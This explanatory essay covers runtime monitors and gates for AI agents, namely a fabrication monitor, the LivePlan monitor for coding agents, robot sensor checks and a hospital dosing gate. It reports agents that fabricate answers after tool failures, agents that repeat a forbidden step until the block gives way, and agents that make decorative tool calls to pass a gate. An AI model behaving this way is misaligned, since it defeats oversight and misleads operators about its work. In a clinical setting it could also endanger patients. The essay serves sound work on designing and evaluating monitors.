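A receipt can be genuine even when the result is incomplete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested a monitor on agents whose files, databases and web requests sometimes failed. Once an error has appeared, a second and stronger language model reviews each step and can advise the agent. Before the agent submits its final answer, the monitor makes up to four checks:

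1. Code checks whether any of the main values in the answer appears in a tool's output.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the result from the retrieved data.
4. The second model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once. The researchers wrote most of the checks as code because an early version, which used a language model to judge whether answers were invented, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

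Across four agents and 2,100 attempts with faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. But supervision required an average of 6.4 calls per attempt from the second model, and one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer correct answers with the monitor than without it. The recalculation step also misread some tasks and rejected correct answers.

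The monitor helped least when data was cut off, reducing confident wrong answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. The tool had reported no error, so nothing triggered the monitor, and recalculating from the same rows would have given the same wrong total. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 attempts with this fault.

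The hospital gate could fail in the same way if the laboratory search returned an incomplete list that left out the latest result. A potassium level from three hours ago would pass the four-hour limit even if a newer one existed. The database could prevent this by also returning the number of results it holds, so the gate can check that all of them arrived.

### A monitor for programming agents

LivePlan, which Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, checks that a software-repair agent follows a required procedure. The agent is meant to find the fault, reproduce it, change the code and test the change. LivePlan checks each step against fixed rules before the step runs. It blocks the agent from changing code before it has located the fault, from finishing without a change, and from submitting an untested change. It also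 blocks repeated loops. For milder problems, such as seven steps in a row on the same stage, it lets the step run and gives the agent advice.

On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, LivePlan raised the share of problems solved from 21.8% to 34.1% for DeepSeek-V3, from 13.2% to 28.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 52.5% to 58.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. The rules took a few milliseconds, and the advice cost between $0.01 and $0.06 per problem.

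Much of this gain probably comes from the advice, which a stronger model usually wrote. When standard messages replaced the advice, the gains fell to 3.2, 5.8 and 1.7 points. The results therefore support monitoring combined with expert help more strongly than blocking alone.

LivePlan also stops blocking after five consecutive attempts, so that the agent doesn't get stuck. Some agents repeated the forbidden step until it went through. Serious violations remained in 34.4% of finished attempts on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 55.6% without the monitor. Lifting the block after repeated attempts may be acceptable for code that a person will review before use, but the hospital gate should keep the order on hold and pass the case to a clinician.

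### Checking sensors before a robot moves

A camera image arrives without a call, so a gate must check the image itself. The most basic check is the image's age. If a camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds, for example, the robot's controller can reject any image more than 150 milliseconds old. The camera has to record the time of capture, because software that stamps images on arrival would make a repeated old image look new.

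An age check should catch a frozen wrist camera like the one in Suh and colleagues' tests, and it would have about 20 steps to do so before the robot's movements changed much. But it can't detect a dirty lens or a camera knocked out of position, because those pictures are still current.

Comparing independent sensors can reveal some of these faults. For example, the controller could calculate the gripper's height from its joint angles and again from a camera image. If each estimate has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 mm. An alarm set at three standard deviations, about 8.5 mm, would go off falsely in about 0.27% of checks, or about three times a minute at 20 checks a second.

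If the controller waits for three disagreements in a row, false alarms drop to about one in 700 hours, and the delay is only 100 milliseconds. This false alarm rate assumes errors are independent from one check to the next, which they often aren't, so an engineer should set the limit using recordings from the robot. Comparing two sensors also doesn't reveal which one is wrong, and both may fail together if they share a cable or power supply.

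If either check fails, the robot needs a safe stop that doesn't depend on the faulty sensor. An arm moving through empty space can usually halt. An arm that halts while pressing on something may keep pressing, and one that opens its gripper may drop what it is holding. Stopping the hospital agent also carries a risk, because leaving a patient at 2.8 untreated is dangerous. A blocked order therefore has to reach a clinician within a set time.

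These checks confirm that a reading is valid, but they don't show whether the policy relied on it. The robot that failed to put a pen in its holder at new table heights would have passed both checks, because its cameras worked and, as far as the experiment shows, its joint readings were accurate. A closer equivalent of the dose check would be a separate program that locates the holder and blocks any movement aimed at the wrong height. That could prevent the mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the policy had used its cameras.

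### What a gate can get wrong

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines two properties of an ideal gate. A *sound* gate never lets an unsafe sequence of actions through, and a *transparent* gate never blocks or changes a compliant one. Either is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or allowing everything. The cost of falling short of transparency is

U = P(the gate changes or blocks an action | the action was compliant)

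An incomplete rule can block many valid orders. If a tenth of the hospital's potassium requests already include a recent result, a gate that requires a new search would wrongly block about six orders a day. The rule should therefore accept any recent reading that the gate can confirm in the database. Rules can also be too lenient. The five checks above don't include kidney function, although patients whose kidneys work poorly may need less potassium.

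Software checks add little delay, but a referral can take much longer because a clinician has to be free to look at the case. Frequent false blocks would make the wait longer and might lead busy clinicians to approve orders without reading them.

A gate also can't correct wrong data from the tool. If the laboratory mislabels a blood sample, the record can show the right patient, the right test and a recent time, but someone else's value. A signed receipt would only confirm that the database returned that value.

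An agent can also pass the gate with decorative calls, whose results it ignores. An agent that always orders 30 mEq would still have its order approved whenever the potassium level is 3.2. The dose check blocks its orders at other levels, so patients are still protected. But the check works only because a simple formula gives the right dose, and ordinary software could apply that formula without an agent. If the agent has to judge how far to reduce a dose for poor kidney function, the gate can confirm that it fetched the kidney result, but the operator would still need substitution tests to check whether the result affected the dose.

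The published tests were run under conditions very different from those in a hospital ward. Lin and colleagues used fictional patients, Kaynar and colleagues used a sandbox, Basu used synthetic replies, and Roh and Han used encyclopedia questions. Liu and colleagues used real software faults, but a bad repair in their tests harmed nobody. None of these experiments measured whether injuries were prevented, whether false blocks delayed treatment, or how clinicians handle referrals, and none involved a physical robot.

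A hospital could first run its gate without letting it block anything, so that clinicians can judge what it would have blocked. This would measure false blocks fairly quickly, but missed errors are harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the gate lets through fewer than one in 1,000 unsafe orders, the hospital would need to see it catch about 3,000 of them without a miss. It would have to create most of these orders deliberately, in a copy of the system with no real patients.
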